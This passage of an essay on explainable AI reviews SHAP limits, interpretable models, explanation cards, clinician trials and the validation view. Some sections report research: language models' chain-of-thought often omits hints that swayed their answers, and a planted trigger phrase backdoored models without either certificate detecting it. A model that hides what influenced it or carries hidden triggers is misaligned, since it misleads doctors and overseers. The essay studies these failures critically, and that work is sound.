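|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | The gradient is limited and changes gradually |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| Counterfactual | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth is limited |
| Rule that usually holds in a range of cases | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited, or the rule has no exceptions |

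The result for SHAP is the most surprising, since SHAP uses the model's behaviour across much of the data, not just near one person. Collecting more explanations doesn't help if each one is uninformative. A developer can solve the problem by stating that the model is simple in the required sense, or by guaranteeing that the explanation changes only slightly between similar cases. Günther and colleagues argue that without one of these assurances, the recipient cannot deduce anything tangible. They "find it hard to imagine" that current local post-hoc methods would be appropriate for auditing, regulation or high-risk uses, including under the AI Act.

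The mathematics doesn't fully support that conclusion. The negative results assume a recipient who knows almost nothing about the model, and real models may be much smoother than the worst case. The 2025 paper notes that people have built accurate image classifiers whose gradients change gradually. Its definition also concerns what an explanation reveals about the whole model, whereas an applicant may care only about her own refusal, and it doesn't measure how much information an explanation carries. But the recipient can't tell from the explanation whether the model meets the conditions, so it is reasonable to expect the developer to show that it does.

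### Using interpretable models from the start

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. An explanation simpler than the model must differ from it somewhere, or it could replace the model. If the explanation matches the model in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and the recipient doesn't know which cases those are. An interpretable model avoids this problem because its own calculation is the explanation.

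One of her examples concerns COMPAS, the secret tool that produced Eric Loomis's risk scores. On data from Broward County in Florida, a short list of rules predicted arrests within two years about as accurately as COMPAS did. The rules predicted an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant could see that the rules count his age and sex against him, object to that, and check whether the court has his record right.

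Simple models often do about as well as complex ones on data in tables with meaningful columns, such as income or blood pressure. For such data, Rudin considers the usual objection to interpretable models, that they are less accurate, largely a myth. The objection is stronger for images, sound and text. For example, nobody has a short list of rules about pixels that reads scans as well as a deep network. Rudin's group has built networks that compare parts of an image with parts of stored examples, and a person can inspect the comparison. Other researchers have shown that such networks can treat two patches as similar when people see no resemblance, which again raises the question of whether the explanation is faithful to what the network did.

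Finding the best small model is also a hard computational problem and takes expert knowledge of the subject. Even a small loss of accuracy can outweigh the benefit of interpretability. A model that is one percentage point less accurate makes 1,000 more errors in 100,000 decisions, and its users would have to catch at least that many extra errors to compensate. A hospital or bank can build both kinds of model on its own data and measure how much accuracy, if any, it would lose with the interpretable one, without settling the general dispute.

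### Proving which features are enough

Another approach keeps the complex model but uses a proof instead of estimating each feature's contribution. A *logic-based explanation* is a set of features whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take.

In the two-feature example, the bank refuses applicants who score 25 or more. The applicant's short time in her job is enough for a refusal, because it gives a score of 30 with low debts and 60 with high debts. Her high debts alone would not be enough, since she would have scored 20 with a long time in the job. The proof therefore includes only her time in the job. Yet when the bank compared her with all applicants, SHAP gave her debts twice as many points as her time in the job. The two explanations differ because SHAP divided up the score, whereas the refusal depends only on whether the score reaches 25. The proof would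 be more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to change.

To find such a set for a larger model, a program starts with all the features fixed at the applicant's values. It frees one feature and uses a verifier to check whether the decision could then change. If it could, the program fixes the feature again, and otherwise it leaves the feature free. Once the program has tried every feature, the ones still fixed are sufficient, and it can't drop any of them. Trying the features in another order might have produced a different, possibly smaller set.

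Each step requires solving a formal verification problem, so the method works well for decision trees but scales poorly to large neural networks. The verifier also considers combinations of feature values that no real applicant has, which can add unnecessary features to the set. For a medical image, the set might include a large share of the pixels, and a doctor would learn little from it.

Researchers can shorten the explanations by allowing only small changes to the free features or by accepting rules that hold in most cases, but both weaken the guarantee. Günther and colleagues found in their 2025 analysis that a rule covering a range of cases without exceptions is informative however complex the model is, but a rule that holds only 99 per cent of the time is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth.

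### Explanation cards

Some of the same researchers have proposed a less demanding remedy in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026). The provider would attach a plain-language card to each explanation, stating which conclusions the explanation supports.

In one hypothetical case, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank tells her that she would have received the loan if she had $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. Her plan assumes that having more than $14,000 would also be acceptable, and that being two years older makes no difference. The bank's counterfactual explanation supports neither assumption. With a complicated model, an applicant could do what the bank suggested and be refused again because she is older.

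For their sample card, the researchers trained a decision tree on German credit data. The card advises an applicant to open a savings account and put at least 100 Deutschmarks in it. According to the card, any larger amount also works as long as she does not open a checking account, and her housing and other loans don't matter, but a change of job or in the number of her dependants might alter the decision. To produce the card, the provider must find a range for each feature within which every combination leads to approval. The researchers prove that a counterfactual with such a range is informative, and the card also shows when the range is very small.

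A card for SHAP can show that an explanation is unusable. In another example, a doctor plots the SHAP values for age from a model that predicts heart disease. The values rise with age, so the doctor would conclude that greater age raises the predicted risk. But when the researchers increased one patient's age and kept everything else the same, the predicted risk fell, because the SHAP values of other features can also depend on age. The card shows how much the prediction changes as age varies for the 50 most similar patients. If the changes differ widely, the doctor knows not to read the plot as an effect of age.

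This requires extra computation from the provider, and each combination of method and use needs its own design. The card for SHAP is still rather technical. Günther and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether people who read the cards make fewer mistakes. The loan card also describes only the current model, so its advice is worth following only if the bank keeps that model or honours the card after changing it.

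### Separate certificates for predictions and explanations

In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, an August preprint, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) argue that tests of accuracy cannot show a hospital that a system has sound reasons for its outputs. Their theorem uses two models that are identical except that one gives a large weight to an extra feature, which is zero in all the test data. The models produce exactly the same outputs in testing, so no measure of accuracy or confidence can distinguish them. Their outputs diverge once the feature becomes active in use. In a synthetic demonstration, the accuracy of the compromised model fell from 82 to 41 per cent.

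The main experiment used 30,066 messages from Telegram channels that report on war, posted between January and June 2026. A simple linear model predicted from the text whether people would forward a message widely. The researchers checked its predictions by *coverage*, which is how often the model's set of possible answers contains the right one. The target was about 90 per cent, and the lowest acceptable figure was 88 per cent. They checked its explanations by measuring how far the model's pattern of feature weights had moved from a reference pattern, on a scale where 0 means no change and 0.20 was the limit.

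The two checks failed under different conditions. With 2,400 training messages, coverage fell from 93 per cent in January to 82 per cent by May as the news changed, while the explanation measure hardly changed. When the researchers cut the training data from 4,000 messages to 300, the explanation measure rose from 0.13 to 0.33, well over the limit, but coverage was still 91 per cent. They found the same pattern in 36,642 Reddit posts about the climate. Removing 70 per cent of the model's weights, starting with the smallest, also raised the explanation measure above its limit while coverage remained acceptable.

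Shakhovska and colleagues then simulated an attack by adding a rare phrase to training messages that people had forwarded widely. The model learned to rely on the phrase, and an attacker who added it to other messages could get 88 per cent of them misclassified, compared with 28 per cent before. Coverage stayed at its target and measured accuracy rose from 73 to 89 per cent. The explanation measure rose from 0.10 to 0.18. They present this as a success for explanations, and the explanation measure was the only one that tracked the attack. But 0.18 is below their limit of 0.20, so the certificate would have remained valid.

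The experiments also don't fully support the term "explanation certificate". For a linear model, the feature weights explain each output exactly, so the explanations were certain to be faithful. The measure detected that the model had changed, or that it had too little data for stable weights. This is useful, but it doesn't show that a heat map or a SHAP value describes a complex model correctly. The researchers acknowledge that their results for language models are only supporting evidence. They planted a trigger phrase in a small language model, and neither certificate revealed it because the audit texts did not contain the phrase.

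The theorem is sound but narrower than the title suggests. It covers only tests on a fixed sample of cases. A tester who could choose the inputs might expose the extra feature by switching it on, without looking inside the model, but she would have to think of it first, which is hard if the feature is a secret phrase. The experiments are limited as evidence about critical decisions because they mostly concern the popularity of messages, and the only medical dataset is a public one on breast cancer. They do support requiring evidence on both predictions and explanations, because good results on one did not guarantee good results on the other.

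### The written reasoning of language models

A language model can explain its answer in ordinary sentences, often by writing out its reasoning first. This text is called a *chain of thought*. Unlike a heat map, it is generated in the same way as the answer, and the answer may depend on it, but it isn't necessarily faithful to what the model did. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) counts a chain of thought as faithful only if the conclusion causally depends on its steps, and if it leaves out nothing important and includes nothing false.

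In the most common test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion that the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

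*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models whose parameters are publicly available, using 498 questions and six types of hint over 41,832 runs. When a hint influenced an answer, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Training method predicted a model's rate better than model size did. The average rate was 53.9 per cent when the hint was a user's opinion.

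These percentages depend on how researchers classify the cases. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 influenced cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The percentages also depend on which text researchers examine. Many models write a long draft before a shorter answer, and a doctor may see only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched both texts for references to the hint in 10,506 influenced cases.

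| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Draft and answer | 32.4% |
| Draft only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

In more than half of the cases, therefore, someone who read only the answer would have missed an influence that the draft mentioned. A keyword search is crude, though, because a text can mention a hint without relying on it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes the opposite objection, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might lead a model to consider an argument that then produces the answer, in which case the reasoning would be incomplete but not invented. The omission still matters to a doctor, who would want to know that the diagnosis had changed when she mentioned her own suspicion. Researchers who monitor models for dangerous behaviour can accept a less complete account, as long as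 it tends to reveal that behaviour.

Medical studies have tested more directly whether the answer depends on the reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed single steps from the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6-R on 486 medical questions, and the answer changed less than 2 per cent of the time. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a small study by Afolabi and colleagues in which only about one step in ten affected the answer by itself. Removing a step improved the predictions about as often as it harmed them. Redundancy could explain part of this, since deleting one of three good reasons for prescribing a drug should not change the prescription.

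Redundancy is a less convincing explanation when the facts of the case change. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) altered clinically important details in medical questions, such as the severity of a condition or whether a finding was present. In about 73 per cent of the cases where the change should have mattered, the reasoning did not reflect it and the answer stayed the same. In one example, the reasoning still described a condition as acute after the edit. A doctor could catch this mistake by comparing the reasoning with the patient's chart, as with the missing ulcer in the blood thinner case. If she read only the reasoning, it would seem to fit the diagnosis.

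Asking the model again, or asking a second model, does not reliably check the reasons. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) compared models on 150 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam and found that consistent answers, and agreement between models, can hide different reasoning or reasoning made up afterwards. It compares such a model to a student who gets the right answer without noticing the subtle sign on the heart tracing that it depended on, and who could therefore misdiagnose the next patient.

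## What experiments show about explanations and human judgement

Even a faithful explanation helps catch an error only if the reader notices that something is wrong. Researchers have tested this by giving people AI advice, some of it wrong, with and without explanations, and counting the correct decisions. Some researchers also ask participants how much they trust the system, but the answers often don't match how well they decide. The best-known experiments used much simpler systems than today's.

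### Clinicians and a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Each online case gave the patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition, was the cause. They assessed two cases alone and then six with an AI model's predictions. The model was reasonably accurate in three of those six cases, and the researchers had deliberately biased it in the other three. A random half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the X-ray with each prediction.

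One biased model gave anyone aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan account, that the model's heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Jabbour said in MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* that the team considered these explanations obvious and had expected clinicians to stop relying on the model.

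| Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the heat maps raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

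The trial was a web survey, so the clinicians couldn't examine the patient again or order another test, as they could have on a ward. Jabbour suggested that clinicians first have to understand what an explanation means. A doctor who doesn't realise that the model is using bone density to estimate age might mistake a highlighted rib for a sign of disease.

Heat maps also added little to accuracy in a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. The surgeons were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and a heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rates the study as relatively free of bias.

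### A transparent model and an unusual apartment

Unfaithful heat maps might explain these results, but other experiments have shown people the model's actual calculation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only the price it produced. The formula used either two facts about the apartment (its floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight.

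In the first experiment, people who saw the two-fact formula were better at guessing what price it would give. They also said they were slightly more confident in it than people who saw only the price from the eight-fact formula, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But on ordinary apartments, their estimates were on average just as far from the model's, although they would have been more accurate if they had followed it more closely.

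The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. Participants who could see the formula had the information needed to work this out, yet they corrected the price less than those who saw no formula. The same happened in a second experiment with prices closer to the national average.

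The other two experiments suggest that the formula distracted people from the apartment. When participants estimated every price before they saw the model, those shown the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the last experiment, some participants saw a note pointing out the unusual layout, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. Interpretable models therefore solve the problem of faithfulness without ensuring that people notice mistakes. A bank might do more good by telling a loan officer that an applicant's file is unusual than by showing every weight in the model.

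### When people and the system are about equally good

Many earlier studies reported that explanations made people more accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people it advised. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 per cent of the time alone and 74.6 per cent with an AI system and its explanations. The system alone was right 87.0 per cent of the time. When the system is more accurate than the people using it, anything that persuades them to agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they never catch one of its errors.

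Bansal and colleagues chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. An early type of language model gave its answer and its confidence. Some participants also saw either highlights of the words that had most influenced the model or explanations that a person had written.

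On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the model 84 per cent. Together they reached 89 per cent when the model showed only its answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when it also highlighted the words behind its answer. Explanations, even those written by a person, did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

This overall result combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and law questions, people who saw an explanation of the model's answer overrode it less often, which made them more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, people who saw the explanation did better when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues think this may be because most people could spot those mistakes on their own, and so learned to rely on the model less.

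Participants liked some of these explanations more than their own results justified. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent of people shown one type of human-written explanation found the AI helpful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its answer and confidence. Doctors surveyed by their hospital could similarly rate a new explanation feature as helpful even if it had not improved their diagnoses.

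### Mazes with visible mistakes

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports conditions in which explanations do help. Across five studies, 731 participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to that exit, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

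The researchers measured *overreliance*, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference. In the largest mazes, with 50 rows and 50 columns, it reduced overreliance and increased accuracy. The researchers attribute this to effort, since a person can solve a small maze about as easily as check a path through it, and the path saves much work only in a large one.

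The explanation's format also mattered. When the researchers described the same path in words, such as "left, up, right, up", people accepted wrong exits about as often as with no explanation, because matching the words to the maze was hard. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit, though that is a very small group. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

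These results fit Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation helps when it lets people verify the answer. They also account for much of the disagreement with the other experiments. People can be certain from a maze's walls that a path is wrong, but a doctor can't be certain from an X-ray that a highlighted area is irrelevant. People can judge a short beer review by reading it in about the time it takes to consider the highlighted words. The apartment formula was hard to use because people first had to notice that the layout was odd. Participants in the first two apartment experiments also received a fixed payment, so they earned nothing extra for careful checking.

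In the maze studies, the simulated AI's errors were unusually easy to spot because every wrong answer came with a visibly broken path. A real system can give a wrong diagnosis with an explanation that contains no obvious mistake. The studies therefore show that people will use a good check when they have one, but they don't show that doctors or loan officers usually have one.

### Automation bias

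Automation bias, which the AI Act and the FDA both warn about, can lead people to disregard information that contradicts a machine's recommendation. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest measurement of its size. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

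| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. They had the image and the training to read it, so they could have disagreed. The test was artificial, since there was no real AI and 30 per cent of the later suggestions were wrong.

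Automation bias did much less damage in a recent trial of a real system for examining lung tissue. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the system's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings by pathologists, about 2 per cent. In only 12 readings did a pathologist do worse by adopting a wrong prediction, and readings improved more often than they worsened. With a system this accurate, automation bias rarely has the chance to cause harm. But a hospital that sees few harmful cases can't conclude that its staff would catch a fault if the system became less accurate, for example after a change of scanner.

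According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to check independently. This is a particular concern for predictions such as Duke's sepsis alarms.

### Why an empty explanation can persuade

People sometimes respond more to being given a reason than to the reason itself. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the person wanted to copy five pages and gave no reason, 60 per cent agreed. When the person added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, 93 per cent agreed, about as many as when the person said they were in a rush. When the person wanted to copy 20 pages, the empty reason made no difference. This suggests that people examine a reason more carefully when more depends on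 it, which gives some hope that they will do so for critical decisions.

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe earlier findings that simply adding an explanation to an AI's output increases trust, and that the explanation can anchor people to the answer it supports. For example, a doctor who reads three reasons for pneumonia spends that time thinking about pneumonia. Unless she also looks for evidence against it, she may feel more certain without learning anything that distinguishes it from heart failure.

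Language models make this problem worse because they can produce fluent reasons for wrong answers as easily as for right ones. In experiments that Mark Steyvers and colleagues published in 2025, people overestimated the accuracy of a language model's answers when these came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations raised people's confidence in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate. The participants were ordinary users answering test questions. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether fluent text increases automation bias in clinicians, although it considers the concern plausible.

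Designers can force people to think before they see the AI's answer, for instance by making them wait. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a study in which such measures reduced overreliance but also made people reject correct advice more often. Participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. If designers choose explanations by asking users which ones they trust, they may therefore choose ones that make decisions worse.

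### Doctors and language models

Trials with language models show that doctors can gain little from access to a good system. Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, describes an experiment in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Half could use GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, and the other half used conventional resources such as manuals and internet searches. The median score was 76 for the GPT-4 group and 74 for the other group. GPT-4 alone scored about 92.

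Later trials were more favourable. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises one in which GPT-4 helped physicians score higher on treatment decisions, though they took longer. In another, from 2026, AI improved diagnoses whether physicians consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. Physicians with AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone in either trial. Both trials compared physicians with and without a language model, so they can't show what the model's reasons contributed.

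*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI's diagnosis from the effect of its explanation. The researchers randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave them all the same 20 cases, with scans and a short description. One group had no AI. The other three each saw one type of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

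| What the radiologists saw | Accuracy of GPT-4's first diagnosis | Change in radiologists' accuracy | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses with reasons | 65% | +2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

The changes are relative to the group without AI, and only the 12.2-point change was statistically significant. The last column covers cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong.

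Step-by-step reasoning produced the best results, 7.2 points better than a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct GPT-4's errors. Their figures on wrong diagnoses don't support that conclusion, because radiologists followed those diagnoses about equally often with and without the reasoning. The gain probably came mostly from cases in which GPT-4 was right.

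Some of the gain may also have come from better diagnoses rather than from reading the reasons, since GPT-4 diagnosed one more of the 20 cases correctly when asked to reason step by step. A regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct still favoured the step-by-step group. But when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning. The figures on wrong diagnoses are also uncertain, because GPT-4 made only four or five errors in the two formats that gave a single diagnosis.

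When the first diagnosis on the list of five and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 80 per cent of the time. This is worrying because the list was meant to help doctors consider several possibilities, as they learn to do, so that they don't settle on one too early.

A citation can also persuade doctors to accept a language model's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a model that cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. When a physician had been wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the model's answer 34 per cent of the time without a supporting citation and 77 per cent of the time with one. When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, the share who kept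 their own answer fell from 92 per cent without a citation to 35 per cent with one.

If the citations caused both changes, they would help overall only when cases where the model is right and the doctor is wrong outnumber the opposite cases by more than about four to three. The citations may not have caused all of the change, because the physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer. Physicians who already found the answer convincing may have been more willing to say that the source supported it.

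*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study, reports that a model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased answers greatly reduced the benefit, and adding written reasoning, in the form of a chain of thought, did not restore it. Overall, language models' reasons seem to raise average accuracy more than heat maps do, but doctors still don't reliably use them to reject wrong answers.

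These trials become outdated faster than most medical research. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models make fewer mistakes on cases like these. Doctors who follow their advice should therefore be more accurate, but they could also find the remaining errors harder to notice. Most of the trials also use written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* makes this point about earlier research and instead tests a system that makes suggestions by voice while the doctor is still questioning the patient.

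### The average effect across studies

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

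The same researchers have since built a version that updates itself and covers only generative AI, which includes language models. In the run they describe, it combined 1,955 results from 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an average person with AI would outperform about 70 per cent of people working alone. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations.

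Vaccaro and colleagues also found larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002). This is the most encouraging recent result for explanations, but it has several weaknesses. The researchers did not randomly assign explanations, so the experiments that included them may differ from the others in other ways. They also tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and treat the result as exploratory. Most importantly, they compared people with AI to people without it. If explanations merely make people follow the AI more often, and the AI is more accurate than they are, this comparison will still show a larger gain, as it did with the fake hotel reviews.

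AI agents did most of the work for the new analysis, from choosing the papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. The combined experiments vary widely in task and outcome, including creative quality and speed as well as accuracy, so the averages are a poor prediction for any particular hospital or bank.

### What the public says it wants

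Whether people want explanations is a separate question from whether explanations help them. In seven studies published in 2022, Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues surveyed 2,475 people and found that they valued explanations of AI decisions across a wide range of uses. Respondents considered explanations more important when the stakes were high and when the system was allocating something scarce.

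When respondents had to choose between an explainable system and a more accurate one, however, they tended to prefer accuracy, most strongly under the same conditions of high stakes and scarcity. These views are consistent, since a patient may want an explanation for a transplant decision more than for a film recommendation and still prefer the system that makes fewer fatal mistakes.

Whether people value accuracy or explanation more seems to depend on what the AI is used for. In a study published in 2021 by Sabine van der Veer and colleagues, 36 members of the public on two British citizens' juries heard evidence from experts and discussed four uses of AI. The jurors generally favoured accuracy over explanation for diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, but considered explanation at least as important as accuracy for recruitment and criminal justice. Such a small group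 can't represent a country, but unlike most survey respondents, the jurors had time to hear arguments on both sides.

Both studies asked people to suppose they knew each system's accuracy, which patients and defendants rarely know. A preference for accuracy over explanation doesn't support using a system whose accuracy nobody has measured, and it doesn't show that people would trust a developer's own accuracy figure.

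## The argument that tested reliability is enough

On the Validation View, people should judge a black box by its results, as they judge medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. They still can't fully explain why lithium steadies moods, but patients take both drugs because they help.

### Why results can outweigh theories

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for this position in 2019. His argument is about medicine and has five steps:

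1. An expert's explanation is only as good as the theory behind it. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they understand nearly all the causes involved.
2. Medical theories are often incomplete, and some are false.
3. In medicine, a careful trial is therefore usually better evidence that a treatment works than a theory of why it should.
4. The same is true of systems that diagnose or predict, so good test results can justify using one that nobody can explain.
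5. A less accurate system leads to more missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests. Choosing it because it is easier to explain harms patients, unless some other benefit makes up for this.

London therefore rejects any general requirement that medical AI be explainable. He says that without assurance of such a benefit, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) quotes this passage in order to criticise it.

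The history of breast cancer surgery supports his second step. For much of the twentieth century, the standard operation was the radical mastectomy, which removed the breast, the chest muscles under it and the armpit lymph nodes. Surgeons reasoned that taking more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. When researchers finally ran trials, women who had less drastic operations survived just as long. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and retinol, which researchers hoped would prevent the disease. More of them developed lung cancer and died than in the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

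London's examples give reason to doubt that a doctor can judge whether a model's reasons are good. A surgeon in 1950 would have approved of a program that recommended radical mastectomy for the reason surgeons then accepted. The examples don't show that explanations of models are false, because the theories that failed were about the body, and an explanation of an AI output describes a model. A heat map can accurately show what a network relied on even if doctors misunderstand the disease.

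London adds that an explanation can lead to new errors. One model that predicted which patients would return to hospital gave weight to a negative cocaine test. This doesn't tell a doctor how to keep anyone out of hospital, but she might mistake the association for a cause and act on it. He also points out that doctors often can't say how they weigh a patient's age against other illnesses, and that a program's accuracy is easier to test than a doctor's.

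London's conditions are strict. Regulators should limit each system to the specific tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers should test it on data from varied settings and find out where its accuracy breaks down. Before hospitals adopt it, trials should compare its effect on patients with that of current practice, and hospitals should keep checking it afterwards. The FDA clears many devices on much less evidence than this. London's argument also does not support a general practitioner asking an untested chatbot for a diagnosis.

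### What makes a system reliable

Test results are one reason to think a system is reliable, but a hospital might also consider how the system's developers worked and how similar systems have performed. Under computational reliabilism, all of this is evidence that the system is reliable. The view comes from process reliabilism, the theory of knowledge that a belief is justified if it results from a generally reliable process. *Grounds for trust* (2019) applied this theory to computer simulations. In its example, Peter is justified in believing that 2 + 2 = 4, even without knowing how his brain counts, because counting small numbers usually gives the right answer.

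Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extend this idea to medical AI. They imagine a program that calculates chemotherapy doses, and argue that staff are justified in believing its results if it gives trustworthy ones most of the time. They take over four kinds of evidence for this from the work on simulations:

- Verification and validation, in which developers compare the program's outputs with known solutions and with experimental data. This is testing, not formal verification.
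- Robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects the core of the model or only a simplification in it.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, which shows whether the developers' methods have worked before.
- Expert knowledge, including specialists' judgement of the system and its results.

Durán and Jongsma also argue against relying on post-hoc explanations. If a doctor can't trust a black box without an explanation, and a second program produces the explanation, she needs a reason to trust the second program. Explaining that program would take a third. At some point she has to accept a program because it is reliable, so she might as well do so at the start. This argument doesn't apply to interpretable models, which need no second program. Durán and Jongsma are also inconsistent about transparency. They say their theory does not require it, but later call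 it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

"Most of the time" is a low standard for chemotherapy. A program that gave one patient in ten a fatal dose would meet it.

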